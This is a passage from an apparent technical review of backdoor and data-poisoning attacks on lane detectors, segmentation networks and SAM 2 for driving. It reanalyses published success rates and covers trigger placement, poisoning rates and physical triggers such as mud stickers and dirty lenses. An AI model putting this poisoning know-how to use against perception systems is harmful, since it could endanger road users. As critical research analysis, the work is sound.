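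The high score for failure is harder to explain. A 60-pixel shift should put every original point outside the 20-pixel tolerance, so the formula should give a score near zero. The score may be high because the calculation also counts rows where neither the label nor the prediction has a lane point. If about half of the rows are empty, a model that ignored the trigger would score about 50%.

The highest realistic score is the detector's clean accuracy, since a detector is unlikely to place shifted lanes more accurately than real ones. A rough way to compare results is to measure how far the ASR has risen from 53% towards clean accuracy:

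$$\frac{\text{ASR} - 53}{\text{ACC} - 53}$$

The table applies this to the moved trigger. The last column is a recalculation from the published figures.

| Detector | White patch, moved | BadLANE, unmoved | BadLANE, moved | BadLANE, moved, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 53.44% | 94.43% | 86.52% | 80% |
| UFLD v2 | 53.87% | 94.72% | 71.49% | 43% |
| PolyLaneNet | 52.86% | 86.65% | 78.14% | 70% |
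| RESA | 52.95% | 96.37% | 88.45% | 81% |

BadLANE's advantage over the white patch is larger on this scale, because the moved patch scores about 2% or less. BadLANE's weakness on UFLD v2 is also easier to see, because its ASR of 71% there is less than halfway between no effect and the best realistic result.

The ASR is almost useless for judging the straightening attack. On LaneATT, the white patch scored 93.20%, the blended picture 93.16%, the cones 93.24% and BadLANE 93.32%. On PolyLaneNet, the cones scored slightly higher than BadLANE. This is probably because most lanes are already straight, so the attacker's labels hardly differ from the originals. Xu et al. (2020) estimate in *CurveLane-NAS* that about 30% of TuSimple and 2% of CULane, a larger dataset with many city streets, contain curves. When Tabelini and colleagues limited PolyLaneNet to straight lines, its accuracy on TuSimple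 was still 88.63%. Zhang and colleagues poisoned only images with curved lanes, but judging the result would require the score for only the points that straightening moves by more than 20 pixels.

Disappearance attacks give the clearest evidence. The formula can't score them, because an empty label has no points to divide by. A natural alternative, used in later work on lane backdoors, is the share of lanes that vanish. By that measure, a failed attack scores close to the share of lanes the detector misses anyway. Averaged over the test conditions, the white patch scored 9.21% on PolyLaneNet and BadLANE scored 93.24%. On the other three detectors, BadLANE scored between 91% and 97%, and no other attack exceeded 55%.

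For rotation, BadLANE averaged more than 91% on three detectors but only 67.44% on PolyLaneNet, where the other attacks scored 60% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that BadLANE scored lower on PolyLaneNet because rotated lines need more complex polynomials. The other attacks may again have scored high partly because rotation barely moves some points.

These differences affect the paper's headline result, an average gain of 25.15 percentage points over the older attacks. The gains were 61.16 points for disappearance, 24.47 for shifting, 14.53 for rotation and 0.45 for straightening. The four aims have different scores for failure, so the average has no clear interpretation.

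A high share of matching points doesn't show how well a car would drive. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (2020), which introduced LaneATT, describes the TuSimple measure as permissive. Sato and Chen criticise it for treating all points alike, when errors close to the car and in its own lane matter most for steering. In their tests with adversarial road patches, SCNN had higher accuracy than PolyLaneNet, but its predictions made a simulated car stray further from the lane centre.

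### Separating the pixels from the weather

Zhang and colleagues trained BadLANE's trigger generator to imitate a weather-affected trigger as a lane detector would register it. In their loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat f(x + t_m) - \hat f(x + t_e)\|^2 - \lambda\,\|\hat f(x + t_m) - \hat f(x)\|^2$$

Here, $t_e$ is a brown-pixel trigger in a given environment, $t_m$ is the generated trigger, and $\hat f$ gives the features of a clean detector. The first term makes the features of the two triggered images similar, and the second moves them away from those of the clean image. Since $\hat f$ comes from the same type of detector as the target, the attacker must know or guess the target's architecture for this step.

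They then removed the generator and the scattered pixels in turn. The table gives the average ASR in per cent for the 60-pixel shift. "View" covers the unchanged trigger and changes in its position, shape, viewpoint and size, and "weather" covers sunlight, shadow, rain and snow.

| Detector and test | Full BadLANE | Without generated triggers | Static brown patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT, view | 92.54 | 92.31 | 71.25 |
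| LaneATT, weather | 93.07 | 83.12 | 79.33 |
| UFLD v2, view | 89.84 | 91.39 | 72.02 |
| UFLD v2, weather | 94.01 | 84.95 | 69.84 |
| PolyLaneNet, view | 81.17 | 84.31 | 70.87 |
| PolyLaneNet, weather | 86.07 | 75.58 | 70.47 |
| RESA, view | 94.39 | 94.11 | 73.63 |
| RESA, weather | 96.11 | 90.66 | 80.99 |

Replacing the static patch with scattered pixels raised the view score by 13 to 21 percentage points and the weather score by 4 to 15. Adding the generated triggers raised the weather score by a further 5 to 10 points but did little to improve the view score, which fell on UFLD v2 and PolyLaneNet.

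The static patch differs from the scattered pixels in both position and shape, so random placement could account for much of the improvement, as it did for small squares in image classifiers. Testing a solid brown patch at random positions would separate the two effects.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and the average ASR second, in per cent.

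| Detector | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 95.26 / 74.13 | 95.10 / 86.27 | 95.14 / 92.22 | 95.01 / 92.78 | 95.17 / 93.21 | 94.94 / 93.45 |
| UFLD v2 | 95.98 / 84.69 | 95.90 / 88.57 | 95.71 / 90.46 | 95.70 / 91.69 | 95.48 / 91.48 | 94.53 / 91.81 |
| PolyLaneNet | 89.93 / 66.82 | 88.19 / 76.37 | 89.68 / 80.84 | 89.04 / 83.35 | 89.12 / 83.46 | 88.15 / 83.73 |
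| RESA | 96.72 / 88.20 | 96.70 / 92.86 | 96.66 / 93.64 | 96.53 / 95.16 | 96.59 / 95.24 | 95.96 / 94.88 |

They describe the ASR at 1%, or about 36 images, as high. From a starting point of 53%, that is fair for RESA, but LaneATT has risen only halfway to its clean accuracy and PolyLaneNet a little over a third of the way. Most of the improvement comes by 5%.

### Does a count of brown pixels activate the backdoor?

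Zhang and colleagues claim that any pattern with enough brown pixels can activate BadLANE. Their best evidence is a test with ten new mud pictures that differed in size, density and viewing angle. In changed weather, these pictures scored 0.29 percentage points higher than the scattered pixels on UFLD v2 and 0.20 points higher on RESA.

That does not establish a threshold, because all ten pictures showed mud and so shared its texture and irregular outline as well as its colour. The number of brown pixels is also not the only thing that matters, since moving them around the frame lowered the ASR on all four detectors (from 94.72% to 71.49% for UFLD v2).

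A direct test would add brown pixels to the same frames a few at a time, for example from 0 to 2,000, and record how far the lanes move. If there is a threshold, the lanes in each frame would stay in place and then jump by about 60 pixels at about the same pixel count. Each frame would need to be analysed separately, because an average could turn many sharp jumps into a smooth curve. Further tests could keep the count at 900 and change only the colour, density or position. Measuring movement in pixels would also avoid the problem that doing nothing scores 53%.

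### Triggers placed by a sensitivity map

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) keeps BadLANE's description of a trigger as coloured pixels in a region, but changes how the attacker chooses the place and the pixels. Its attack, DBALD, uses a clean detector to estimate how strongly each part of the road affects the output. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then paints the trigger in a sensitive area as mud or a traffic cone that matches the scene. The attacker has to know the victim model's architecture.

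The tests covered four detectors on CULane and TuSimple, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for mud triggers, averaged over the disappearance and shifting attacks and, on CULane, the rotation attack as well.

| Detector | CULane: cones | CULane: BadLANE | CULane: DBALD | TuSimple: cones | TuSimple: BadLANE | TuSimple: DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
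| LaneATT | 63.73 | 54.56 | 76.41 | 89.22 | 89.51 | 90.84 |
| ADNet | 63.34 | 54.57 | 66.50 | 59.78 | 63.33 | 80.66 |
| SCNN | 67.07 | 66.39 | 70.74 | 92.76 | 90.38 | 93.54 |
| RESA | 69.07 | 68.85 | 73.39 | 92.29 | 91.83 | 95.43 |

In the "cones" columns, Liao and colleagues used their own version of Han and colleagues' attack. DBALD had the highest average in all eight comparisons. Liao and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.87 percentage points, but DBALD led the best earlier attack by less than 5 points in six of the eight.

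The scores on CULane look low partly because the detectors are less accurate there. LaneATT's ASR for shifted lanes was 74.19%, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 74.20%, so the backdoor moved lanes about as accurately as the detector found real ones.

Trigger size complicates the comparison, because the older triggers had 900 pixels while DBALD could repaint 1,600 (40 by 40). DBALD's ASR depended strongly on this size. For shifted lanes on LaneATT and CULane, it was 32.15% at 10 by 10 pixels, 74.19% at 40 by 40 and 70.62% at 50 by 50. The lowest result means that a failed shift scores at most about 32% in this test, so the 53% from TuSimple doesn't apply to CULane.

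Liao and colleagues compared placing triggers with the sensitivity map to placing the same kind of trigger at random. On CULane, the map raised the average ASR by 3.21 points on LaneATT and 6.77 on RESA. With random placement, DBALD still beat the older attacks on LaneATT but fell slightly behind the cones and BadLANE on RESA. Placement therefore explains all of DBALD's lead on RESA but only a small part of its lead on LaneATT, where trigger size or appearance must account for the rest.

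The paper's CVPR 2026 supplement reports further experiments on DBALD. In one, Liao and colleagues used LaneATT's sensitivity map to place triggers for RESA. The ASR for shifted lanes was 71.49%, compared with 76.86% using RESA's own map and 69.37% using random placement. Most of the benefit of using a map thus depends on having one from the target model's architecture, but an attacker without one would lose little, since random placement already gives most of the effect.

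## Segmentation networks: wrong labels for individual pixels

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to change thousands of labels, including those of pixels the trigger doesn't cover. For example, if the car covers 20,000 pixels and the trigger on its door is 20 by 20 pixels, changing only the trigger's 400 pixels to road would leave 98% of the car still labelled as car.

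### How a trigger affects other pixels

A grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or a car door, and a network needs the surroundings to tell which. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *ConSeg*, describe a common way of taking in more of them, atrous convolution, which spreads a filter's weights apart. In one dimension, a filter with three weights computes

$$y_i = w_{-1}\,x_{i-r} + w_0\,x_i + w_1\,x_{i+r}$$

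With $r = 1$ the filter combines direct neighbours, and with $r = 12$ it uses the same three weights to combine values 12 steps away on either side. If earlier layers have shrunk the image eightfold, 12 steps correspond to 96 pixels in the original. The DeepLabV3 network runs several such filters with different spacings side by side, so a trigger on the pavement can influence the features of a car some distance away.

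*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) showed that altering one small region of an image can change the labels in a separate region, even in networks without a backdoor. More accurate networks were more sensitive to these alterations because they use more context.

Context can also make an attack harder. Abbasi and colleagues argue that when a car is relabelled as road, the false label is harder to learn because it contradicts what the network has learned about which classes appear together and where.

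### Success per pixel

Lan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, define the attack success rate (ASR) as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N_{\text{victim}}}$$

where $N_{\text{victim}}$ is the number of pixels in the class under attack, such as car, and $N_{\text{success}}$ is the number of those that get the attacker's label. A DeepLabV3 network without a backdoor labelled only 0.13% of car pixels as road, so a failed attack scores almost zero here, unlike in the lane experiments.

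Large objects dominate this score. If a nearby car covers 9,000 pixels and ten distant cars cover 100 each, the ASR is 90% when only the nearby car vanishes.

Clean accuracy is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), calculated from pixels instead of boxes. If 1,000 pixels show pedestrians and the network labels 900 pixels as pedestrian, 800 of them correctly, the IoU for that class is 800 / 1,100, or 73%. The mIoU is the average over all classes. A third score is the mIoU on triggered images, excluding the victim pixels, which shows whether the rest of the scene keeps its correct labels.

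### The influencer attack

The first backdoor attack on segmentation used a black line as its trigger. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) trained three networks to label people as palm trees when the line was present. The attack success rate was 78% to 83%.

Lan and colleagues wanted to make a segmentation network label cars as road, using a trigger that is never on a car, because an attacker can't control where cars stop. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 19 classes. Their trigger was a Hello Kitty picture that covered about 0.6% of the image.

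The study compared three ways of preparing the training images. The first put the trigger in a random place on some other object, and the second put it as close as possible to a car. The third placed the trigger randomly and gave some unrelated pixels wrong labels, which was meant to make the network use more of the image. The table gives the ASR in per cent for DeepLabV3 with a poisoning rate of 5%.

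| Distance from trigger to nearest car pixel in the test | Random place | Close to a car | Random place and extra wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 pixels | 62.13 | 82.45 | 92.46 |
| 60–90 pixels | 62.14 | 57.41 | 91.34 |
| 90–120 pixels | 61.14 | 50.14 | 91.10 |
| 120–150 pixels | 54.74 | 45.62 | 90.75 |

Training with the trigger close to cars helped the attack only when the trigger was also close to them in the test. Random placement gave a lower but steadier ASR, which rose from 27.65% at a 1% poisoning rate to 93.04% at 20%. The backdoor hardly changed clean mIoU, which was 73.56% without it and 73.08% to 73.30% for the three versions in the table.

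Some of the paper's other figures need caution. For all 21 backdoored DeepLabV3 networks on Cityscapes, the mIoU on clean images is exactly 2.00 points higher than on triggered images, which separate measurements would almost never produce. At a poisoning rate of 1% with random placement, the four results by distance for another network, PSPNet, equal DeepLabV3's multiplied by 1.365, to within rounding. SegFormer's results are also a fixed multiple of DeepLabV3's. The PSPNet and SegFormer results therefore can't count as independent confirmation that distance has the same effect on other networks.

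### BadSeg's four kinds of relabelling

The earlier attacks mostly made objects disappear into the background. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced BadSeg, which can make a network label one object as another, an object as background, background as an object, or one kind of background as another. The trigger is a small, partly transparent shape. The attacker uses a substitute model to choose the trigger's settings and the pair of classes, then poisons only the training data.

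The attack results come from BDD100K, a set of varied driving scenes with 10,000 images labelled for segmentation. For Cityscapes, the paper reports only clean scores for networks without a backdoor. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean mIoU, both in per cent.

| Relabelling | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – / 63.21 | – / 58.88 | – / 60.62 |
| Car as person | 93.52 / 62.65 | 90.88 / 50.53 | 93.71 / 57.43 |
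| Car as road | 94.28 / 63.10 | 93.30 / 57.84 | 90.98 / 57.90 |
| Road as car | 98.35 / 62.60 | 97.81 / 49.76 | 95.92 / 58.73 |
| Pavement as road | 93.15 / 62.82 | 93.16 / 49.09 | 90.52 / 57.43 |

ConvNeXt-T's clean score fell by at most 0.6 points and DeepLabV3's by two to three. PSPNet's fell by eight to ten points in three of the four attacks, enough for a customer with a reference score to notice. Zhang and colleagues describe the clean scores as comparable to the originals, which is true of ConvNeXt-T and roughly true of DeepLabV3, but not of PSPNet in those three attacks.

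The ConvNeXt-T results match those the paper lists elsewhere for a poisoning rate of 20%. At 5%, the ASR for the four attacks ranged from 87.94% to 93.49%. Creating false cars had the highest ASR throughout, but this score counts only the pixels in the region where the false car should appear.

BadSeg can also target a single object. When one car carried the trigger and the others were meant to keep their labels, the network labelled 90.76% of that car's pixels as road. In another version, the backdoor was meant to respond only to a trigger on a red car, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.04%. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes attacks on single objects in networks that combine colour and thermal images.

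Neither figure measures how often the model labels the wrong cars as road. The mIoU on the remaining pixels includes those cars, but like mAP it is an average over classes, so it can hide a large drop in one class. A direct test would report how many pixels of untriggered cars, or of blue cars with the trigger, the model labelled as road.

### Position

The trigger's position mattered more when the attack aimed to turn cars into road than when it aimed to turn them into people. With the trigger at the centre of a car, ConvNeXt-T labelled 94.28% of car pixels as road. This attack success rate (ASR) fell to 88.85% with the trigger at a random place on the car and to 70.14% with it outside the car. When the target was people, the ASR was 93.52% with the trigger at the centre, 92.82% at a random place on the car and 90.20% outside it.

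Zhang and colleagues don't explain this difference, or say whether they changed the position in training as well as in testing. Placing the trigger off the car doesn't by itself prevent an attack, since the influencer attack made the network mislabel 93% of car pixels that way. When Zhang and colleagues ran that attack on the same network and dataset as BadSeg, its ASR was 83.14%. BadSeg's ASR was higher than this with its trigger on the car and lower with it off the car, although the influencer trigger stayed near the cars.

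Abbasi and colleagues moved the trigger after training. It was a picture of a motorbike cut from another photograph, and it was meant to make the network label rider pixels as road. At 155 to 293 pixels from its training position, the attack success rate (ASR) was still between 94.05% and 98.59%, whereas a shift of two or three pixels disabled many static triggers in classifiers. Only two test images were suitable at one of these distances, so the exact figures mean little, but the trigger clearly still worked. A likely reason is that a segmentation network has to label objects wherever they appear, and typically has no fully connected layers that give each position its own weights.

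### Shape, size and number

Trigger shape made little difference to BadSeg's attack success rate (ASR). For each of the four aims, the rates for a circle, a square, a triangle and a Batman logo were within three percentage points of one another. Trigger size mattered just as little. For the attack that erased cars, the ASR was 92.30% with a trigger one twelfth as wide as the car, 94.28% at one eighth, 95.16% at one sixth and 93.57% at one quarter.

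Zhang and colleagues consider about one eighth the best trigger size, large enough to detect but too small to disturb the scene. The figures don't support this, because one sixth did better in this attack and the results for relabelling cars as people rise and fall without a pattern. The differences are small and come from single runs, so they may be noise.

Size mattered much more in the influencer attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a trigger 25 pixels wide had an ASR of 0.78%, one of 30 pixels had 14.02% and one of 55 pixels had 73.21%. At 95 pixels the ASR fell to 0.76%, but only because a trigger that large rarely fitted on a single object, and Lan and colleagues left images unpoisoned when it didn't fit. When they placed it anyway, the ASR was 92.46% and clean mIoU fell to 69.31%. The two papers' results are compatible if a trigger on the car can be smaller than one that acts from a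 distance, though the papers also differ in networks, datasets and poisoning rates.

Using more triggers greatly raised the ASR for attacks on background areas. For attacks that relabelled pavement as road, the ASR was 48.64% with one trigger, 93.15% with five and 94.88% with ten. For attacks on cars, extra triggers slightly lowered the ASR.

Spreading the triggers out seems to matter more than covering a larger area. The size test for pavements apparently used five triggers, and the ASR was still 91.41% when each was a third of the usual width. Together, those five cover just over half the area of the single trigger that gave an ASR of 48.64%. A pavement can stretch across the whole picture, so one small trigger may be too far from most of it.

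### Why cars vanish and trains don't

BadSeg's success varied most with the class under attack. The table gives the ASR on ConvNeXt-T when the target was road.

| Class relabelled as road | ASR |
|---|---|
| Car | 94.28% |
| Bicycle | 79.68% |
| Bus | 78.50% |
| Person | 74.98% |
| Truck | 72.64% |
| Rider | 40.54% |
| Motorcycle | 40.51% |
| Train | 1.43% |

One explanation is that the network already represents some classes similarly. Zhang and colleagues averaged the features of all pixels in each class and measured the distances between these averages. Car and road were the second-closest pair, while train and rider were far from most other classes. Across the eight classes in the table, the ASR tended to rise with similarity to road.

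But similarity hardly mattered when they kept cars as the victim class and changed the target. The ASR was 92.50% for sky and at least 90% for all 11 background classes. Cars could be mislabelled as sky almost as easily as road, so the difference between the victim and target classes can't be the main obstacle.

The other explanation is class frequency. Trains are rare in BDD100K, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so few poisoned images contain one and the network has few examples from which to learn to relabel them. Cars are both common and similar to road, so the results in the table are consistent with either explanation.

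A low result in this table may not hold for other attacks. On Cityscapes, the influencer attack caused 64.01% of rider pixels to be labelled as road with 15% of the images poisoned, while Abbasi and colleagues reached 94.54% with 10%. Their method also gives a few pixels inside the victim object the labels of classes that often appear beside the target, so that the false label fits its context better. In a controlled comparison, this raised the ASR on every network they tested.

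These studies used different datasets, networks, triggers and image sizes, so the rise from 41% to 95% has no single cause. Researchers could separate the effects of frequency and similarity by poisoning the same number of pixels from each class in one dataset.

### Transformers and Segment Anything

BadSeg also worked on three transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-S and Swin-T, with an ASR of 90% to 98% across the four kinds of relabelling. Swin-T, which applies attention within small windows, had the highest ASR for all four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other two models' attention over the whole image weakens the signal from a small trigger. Clean mIoU was between 62% and 63%, but they give no scores for the same transformers without a backdoor, so any drop caused by the backdoor is unknown.

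When a user points at an object or draws a box around it, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object, without naming a class. Zhang and colleagues adapted BadSeg to SAM's successor, SAM 2, and tested it on photographs of chemistry laboratories. The attack success rate was 91.34% for distorting the mask, 90.82% for erasing it and 91.66% for adding a false one. They report no scores on clean images for this experiment.

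Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* when they poisoned SAM 2 with an ordinary BadNets patch. On DAVIS, a collection of short videos, the patch erased the mask in 3.5% of frames when the user marked the object with a point, compared with 2.1% for a model without a backdoor. The patch never erased the mask when the user marked the object with a box. They found that clean and triggered frames pushed the model's weights in similar directions during training, so the model did not learn to treat the trigger differently, and its attention stayed on the marked object.

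They then developed a training method that first separates the features of triggered frames from those of clean ones, then teaches the model to return an empty mask. This raised the ASR to 93.0% when the user marked the object with a point and 92.2% with a box. The ASR was only 48.3% when the user supplied a complete mask for the first frame, which gives the model far more information about where the object is. The attacker must control training to use this method, whereas the ordinary patch needs only poisoned data.

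The two studies of SAM 2 also define success differently. In the video study, a frame counts as a success only if the mask is empty, so a backdoor that removed 95% of the object from every frame would score zero. Under BadSeg's general definition, which counts pixels, the same backdoor would score 95%. Part of the gap may therefore come from the scoring, and part from the trigger settings or the change from photographs to video.

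## Transfer to camera images and to retrained models

Researchers use "transfer" for three different properties, and a backdoor can have one without the others. A backdoor transfers to photographs if a model trained on edited images also responds to a real sticker in front of a camera. It transfers between architectures if a trigger that the attacker designed on one network also works when the victim trains a different one. It transfers to a retrained model if a new model built on top of the backdoored one still responds to the trigger.

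### What a camera does to a pixel pattern

A trigger edited into an image file has the same pixel values every time, but when a printed trigger is photographed, the camera's lens, sensor and software each change which pixels the pattern covers or what colours they have.

Distance changes the region. If $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels, an object $W$ metres wide at a distance of $Z$ metres appears about

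$$s = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a Post-it note 7.6 centimetres wide spans 15 pixels at 5 metres, 8 at 10 metres and 4 at 20 metres. For this reason, *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) varies the trigger's size with the size of the object during training. The viewing angle also changes the region. A sign turned 60° away from the camera looks half as wide, and a square on it is no longer square.

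Blur changes colours most in fine patterns. If a lens averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, the row 0, 255, 0, 255 becomes a grey of 127.5, while a solid white square only loses its sharp edges. Scattered pixels lose their colour especially easily. One brown pixel of (101, 67, 33) averaged with three asphalt pixels of (120, 130, 140) gives about (115, 114, 113), which is plain grey. Real mud forms clumps, so it would keep more of its colour.

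Lighting scales all three colour values, as in the earlier example of brown in HSV. The camera's software then adjusts red and blue separately so that white objects look white. If it multiplies red by 0.9 and blue by 1.2, the brown becomes (91, 67, 40).

Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera estimates the other two values from neighbouring pixels. A coloured dot one pixel wide therefore can't reliably keep its colour, so single-pixel triggers that work in edited images don't work reliably when printed. JPEG files also usually store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction, so four neighbouring pixels share one colour. Printing adds further errors because ink can't reproduce every RGB colour. Liu and colleagues require a practical trigger to be printable, to work at any location, and to work at different scales and fields of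 view.

In a small test, Li and colleagues printed some triggered CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. A network trained with a static trigger gave the attacker's label on none of the photographs, while one trained with a randomly mirrored, shrunk and shifted trigger gave it on all of them. They don't say how many photographs they used.

### Triggers that people wear

The first large test with real objects as triggers was on face recognition. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues used a phone to take 2,670 photographs of ten volunteers with a trigger and 535 without, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore seven triggers in turn: coloured dot stickers, white tape, two temporary tattoos, sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers then retrained the last layers of existing face-recognition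 networks, with the trigger in 25% of the training photographs.

On VGG16, six of the triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% to 100%, and clean accuracy stayed at 98% or above. The earrings reached only 69% because of their position, and earrings edited onto the middle of the face reached 99%. Moving other triggers off the face lowered the ASR from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on facial features. Frozen layers may also have contributed, as they may have for the squares that failed in the corners of TinyImageNet images.

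Adding blur, compression and noise to the test photographs left the attack success rate high for sunglasses and the bandana, even where these changes noticeably reduced clean accuracy. For some smaller triggers, the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together.

In most of this study, the training photographs already showed real triggers in varied light, so the results do not test transfer from edited images. The training program also mirrored, rotated and shifted the photographs along with their triggers, which varied the trigger's position. Training and testing used the same ten people and the same phone.

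In one test of transfer to camera images, Wenger and colleagues edited sunglasses or a bandana into the training images, then tested the network on people wearing the real objects. The attack's success rate closely followed its rate on edited test images. Both objects are large and cover the middle of the face, which makes this an easy case.

The dot stickers and tape, which are closest to pixel-pattern triggers, were less reliable when the attacker controlled less of the data. In a version with 75 people, the attacker could supply photographs of only ten and poison a quarter of those photographs. The ASR was still 100% for sunglasses and 98% for the bandana, but it was 85% for the dot stickers and 68% for the tape. In a smaller test with nine classes of objects, a yellow smiley sticker had an ASR above 90% once it appeared in 10% of the training images.

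### Photographed traffic signs

A traffic sign seen from a moving car may be a few dozen pixels wide, whereas a face photograph is a close-up. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on videos from cars and drones. They concluded that poisoning with digitally edited triggers works on classifiers but is not effective against detectors in the real world. Their own method, MORPHING, was effective. According to Dunnett and colleagues, it adds images of real triggers to the training data and inserts extra objects into empty parts of each scene.

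The videos cover more than 40 scenarios with four kinds of trigger, according to Doan and colleagues' *drive by fly by* dataset page. In demonstrations, the trigger made the detector miss stop and give-way signs and report an 80 km/h sign as 110 km/h, though the demonstrations give no success rate.

Dunnett and colleagues tested BadDet+ on Doan and colleagues' photographs. The detectors were trained on street images with a blue square edited onto the signs. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for making signs disappear, first on edited images and then on photographs of signs with a real trigger. "Morph" is Dunnett and colleagues' adaptation of MORPHING.

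| Detector | BadDet+, fixed place | BadDet+, random place | UBA with boxes removed, fixed place | Morph, fixed place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.77 → 59.59 | 83.68 → 62.25 | 59.02 → 14.54 | 13.21 → 15.22 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.90 → 61.95 | 89.38 → 63.20 | 4.21 → 0.53 | 12.89 → 7.72 |
| DINO | 97.75 → 85.16 | 92.31 → 76.75 | 94.40 → 70.28 | 64.29 → 54.87 |
| YOLOv5 | 92.95 → 65.56 | 87.08 → 68.80 | 65.05 → 35.50 | 54.37 → 50.65 |

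BadDet+'s success rate fell by about a third on FCOS and an eighth on DINO, but it still made most of the photographed signs disappear on every detector. Few of these disappearances on Faster R-CNN can be ordinary misses, because the detector with the UBA backdoor missed only 0.53% of the same triggered signs.

Varying the trigger's position during training improved results by one to three percentage points on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, but worsened them by eight points on DINO. The detectors trained with a fixed position had an advantage, because their test photographs showed the trigger in the same position as in training. The test photographs for the detectors trained with random positions showed the trigger high on the sign, low on it or in both places.

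Morph's success fell the least between edited images and photographs, which fits its purpose, but it was already low on edited images. That low success is hard to reconcile with Doan and colleagues' description of their method as "remarkably successful". However, Dunnett and colleagues' test wasn't an exact replication, because they changed the attack to try to make any sign disappear and trained on a different set of images.

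The drop can't be attributed entirely to the camera. The edited images came from the Mapillary street collection and the photographs from Doan and colleagues' set, so the signs, roads and backgrounds also differ. A cleaner test would photograph a sign with and without a real sticker, edit the same sticker into the photograph without one, and compare the edited image with the photograph of the real sticker. The photographs contain only blue triggers, so they can't show whether green would again do better than blue.

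For misclassification, the attack success rate (ASR) alone overstates how well the attack transferred to photographs. With BadDet+ on FCOS, the ASR fell from 96.41% on edited images to 85.16% on photographs, while the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered signs that keep their correct label, rose from 6.75% to 44.41%. At least about 30% of the photographed signs must therefore have received both labels. On DINO, the TDR rose from 2.00% to 18.53%. A weak or distorted trigger may be enough to add a false label without suppressing the correct one.

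On YOLOv5, the older BadDet beat BadDet+ on photographs, as it had on edited images. BadDet had an ASR of 82.08% and a TDR of 21.77%, compared with 67.66% and 30.90% for BadDet+.

### A robot car on an indoor track

In the BadLANE paper, Zhang and colleagues let a backdoored lane detector steer a Jetbot, a small robot car, along a straight track at 1 km/h. The trigger was either A4-sized mud-pattern stickers placed at random on the track or dirt on up to 10% of the lens. An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane.

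They made 20 runs for each combination of trigger and viewing condition, 180 in total.

| Condition | No trigger | Stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, about 100 lux | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted 30° down, about 100 lux | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, about 1,000 lux | 10% | 90% | 75% |

The triggers clearly made the car leave its lane more often, but the differences between conditions are less certain. In bright light, the triggers succeeded in 15 of 20 runs (75%). A standard 95% interval for the true rate extends from about 53% to 89%, so the difference from the other conditions could easily be chance.

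The trial also lacks an important control, which would be to test a detector without a backdoor with the same stickers and dirty lens. Dirt on a tenth of the lens might confuse any lane detector. Leaving the lane is a looser criterion than following the attacker's altered lanes, since the car could leave on either side or for an unrelated reason.

These test conditions differ greatly from those on a road. A car at 100 km/h moves a hundred times as fast as the robot, which leaves less time to recover and adds motion blur. Direct sunlight can reach 100,000 lux, a hundred times the brighter indoor setting. The tested stretch of track had no bends, and the robot followed a simple steering program that relied on the lane detector. A production car may combine several frames and sensors, and a driver may take over. Any of these could reduce the effect of a wrong lane line, although a trigger that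 stays on the lens would affect every frame.

### From one architecture to another

In data poisoning, the attacker releases a poisoned dataset and each victim's network learns the backdoor from scratch, so the trained backdoor does not move between architectures. It is difficult for the attacker to choose a good trigger without knowing which network the victim will train.

BadSeg, the attack on segmentation networks, chooses its trigger settings with a substitute model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with PSPNet, DeepLabV3 and ConvNeXt-T as substitutes and found that the chosen settings were "largely consistent". The search typically selected a single circle or triangle at the object's centre, one eighth as wide as the object, with an intensity of 0.4 or 0.6.

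The agreement is loose, because the search had only four shapes and four intensities to choose from and still alternated between two of each. It also matters less because BadSeg's success hardly depended on the trigger's shape or size. Position mattered more for getting cars labelled as road, and the substitutes agreed on the centre.

They also used the substitutes to find pairs of classes with similar features, such as car and road, and ranked all 171 pairs of the 19 classes. The PSPNet and DeepLabV3 rankings had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 means the same order, and each had a correlation of about 0.79 with the ConvNeXt-T ranking. PSPNet and DeepLabV3 shared 19 of their 20 closest pairs, while ConvNeXt-T shared 13 with each. Two random lists of 20 would share only two or three. But feature similarity poorly predicted which target classes work for cars, so a ranking that carries over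 between networks is of limited use.

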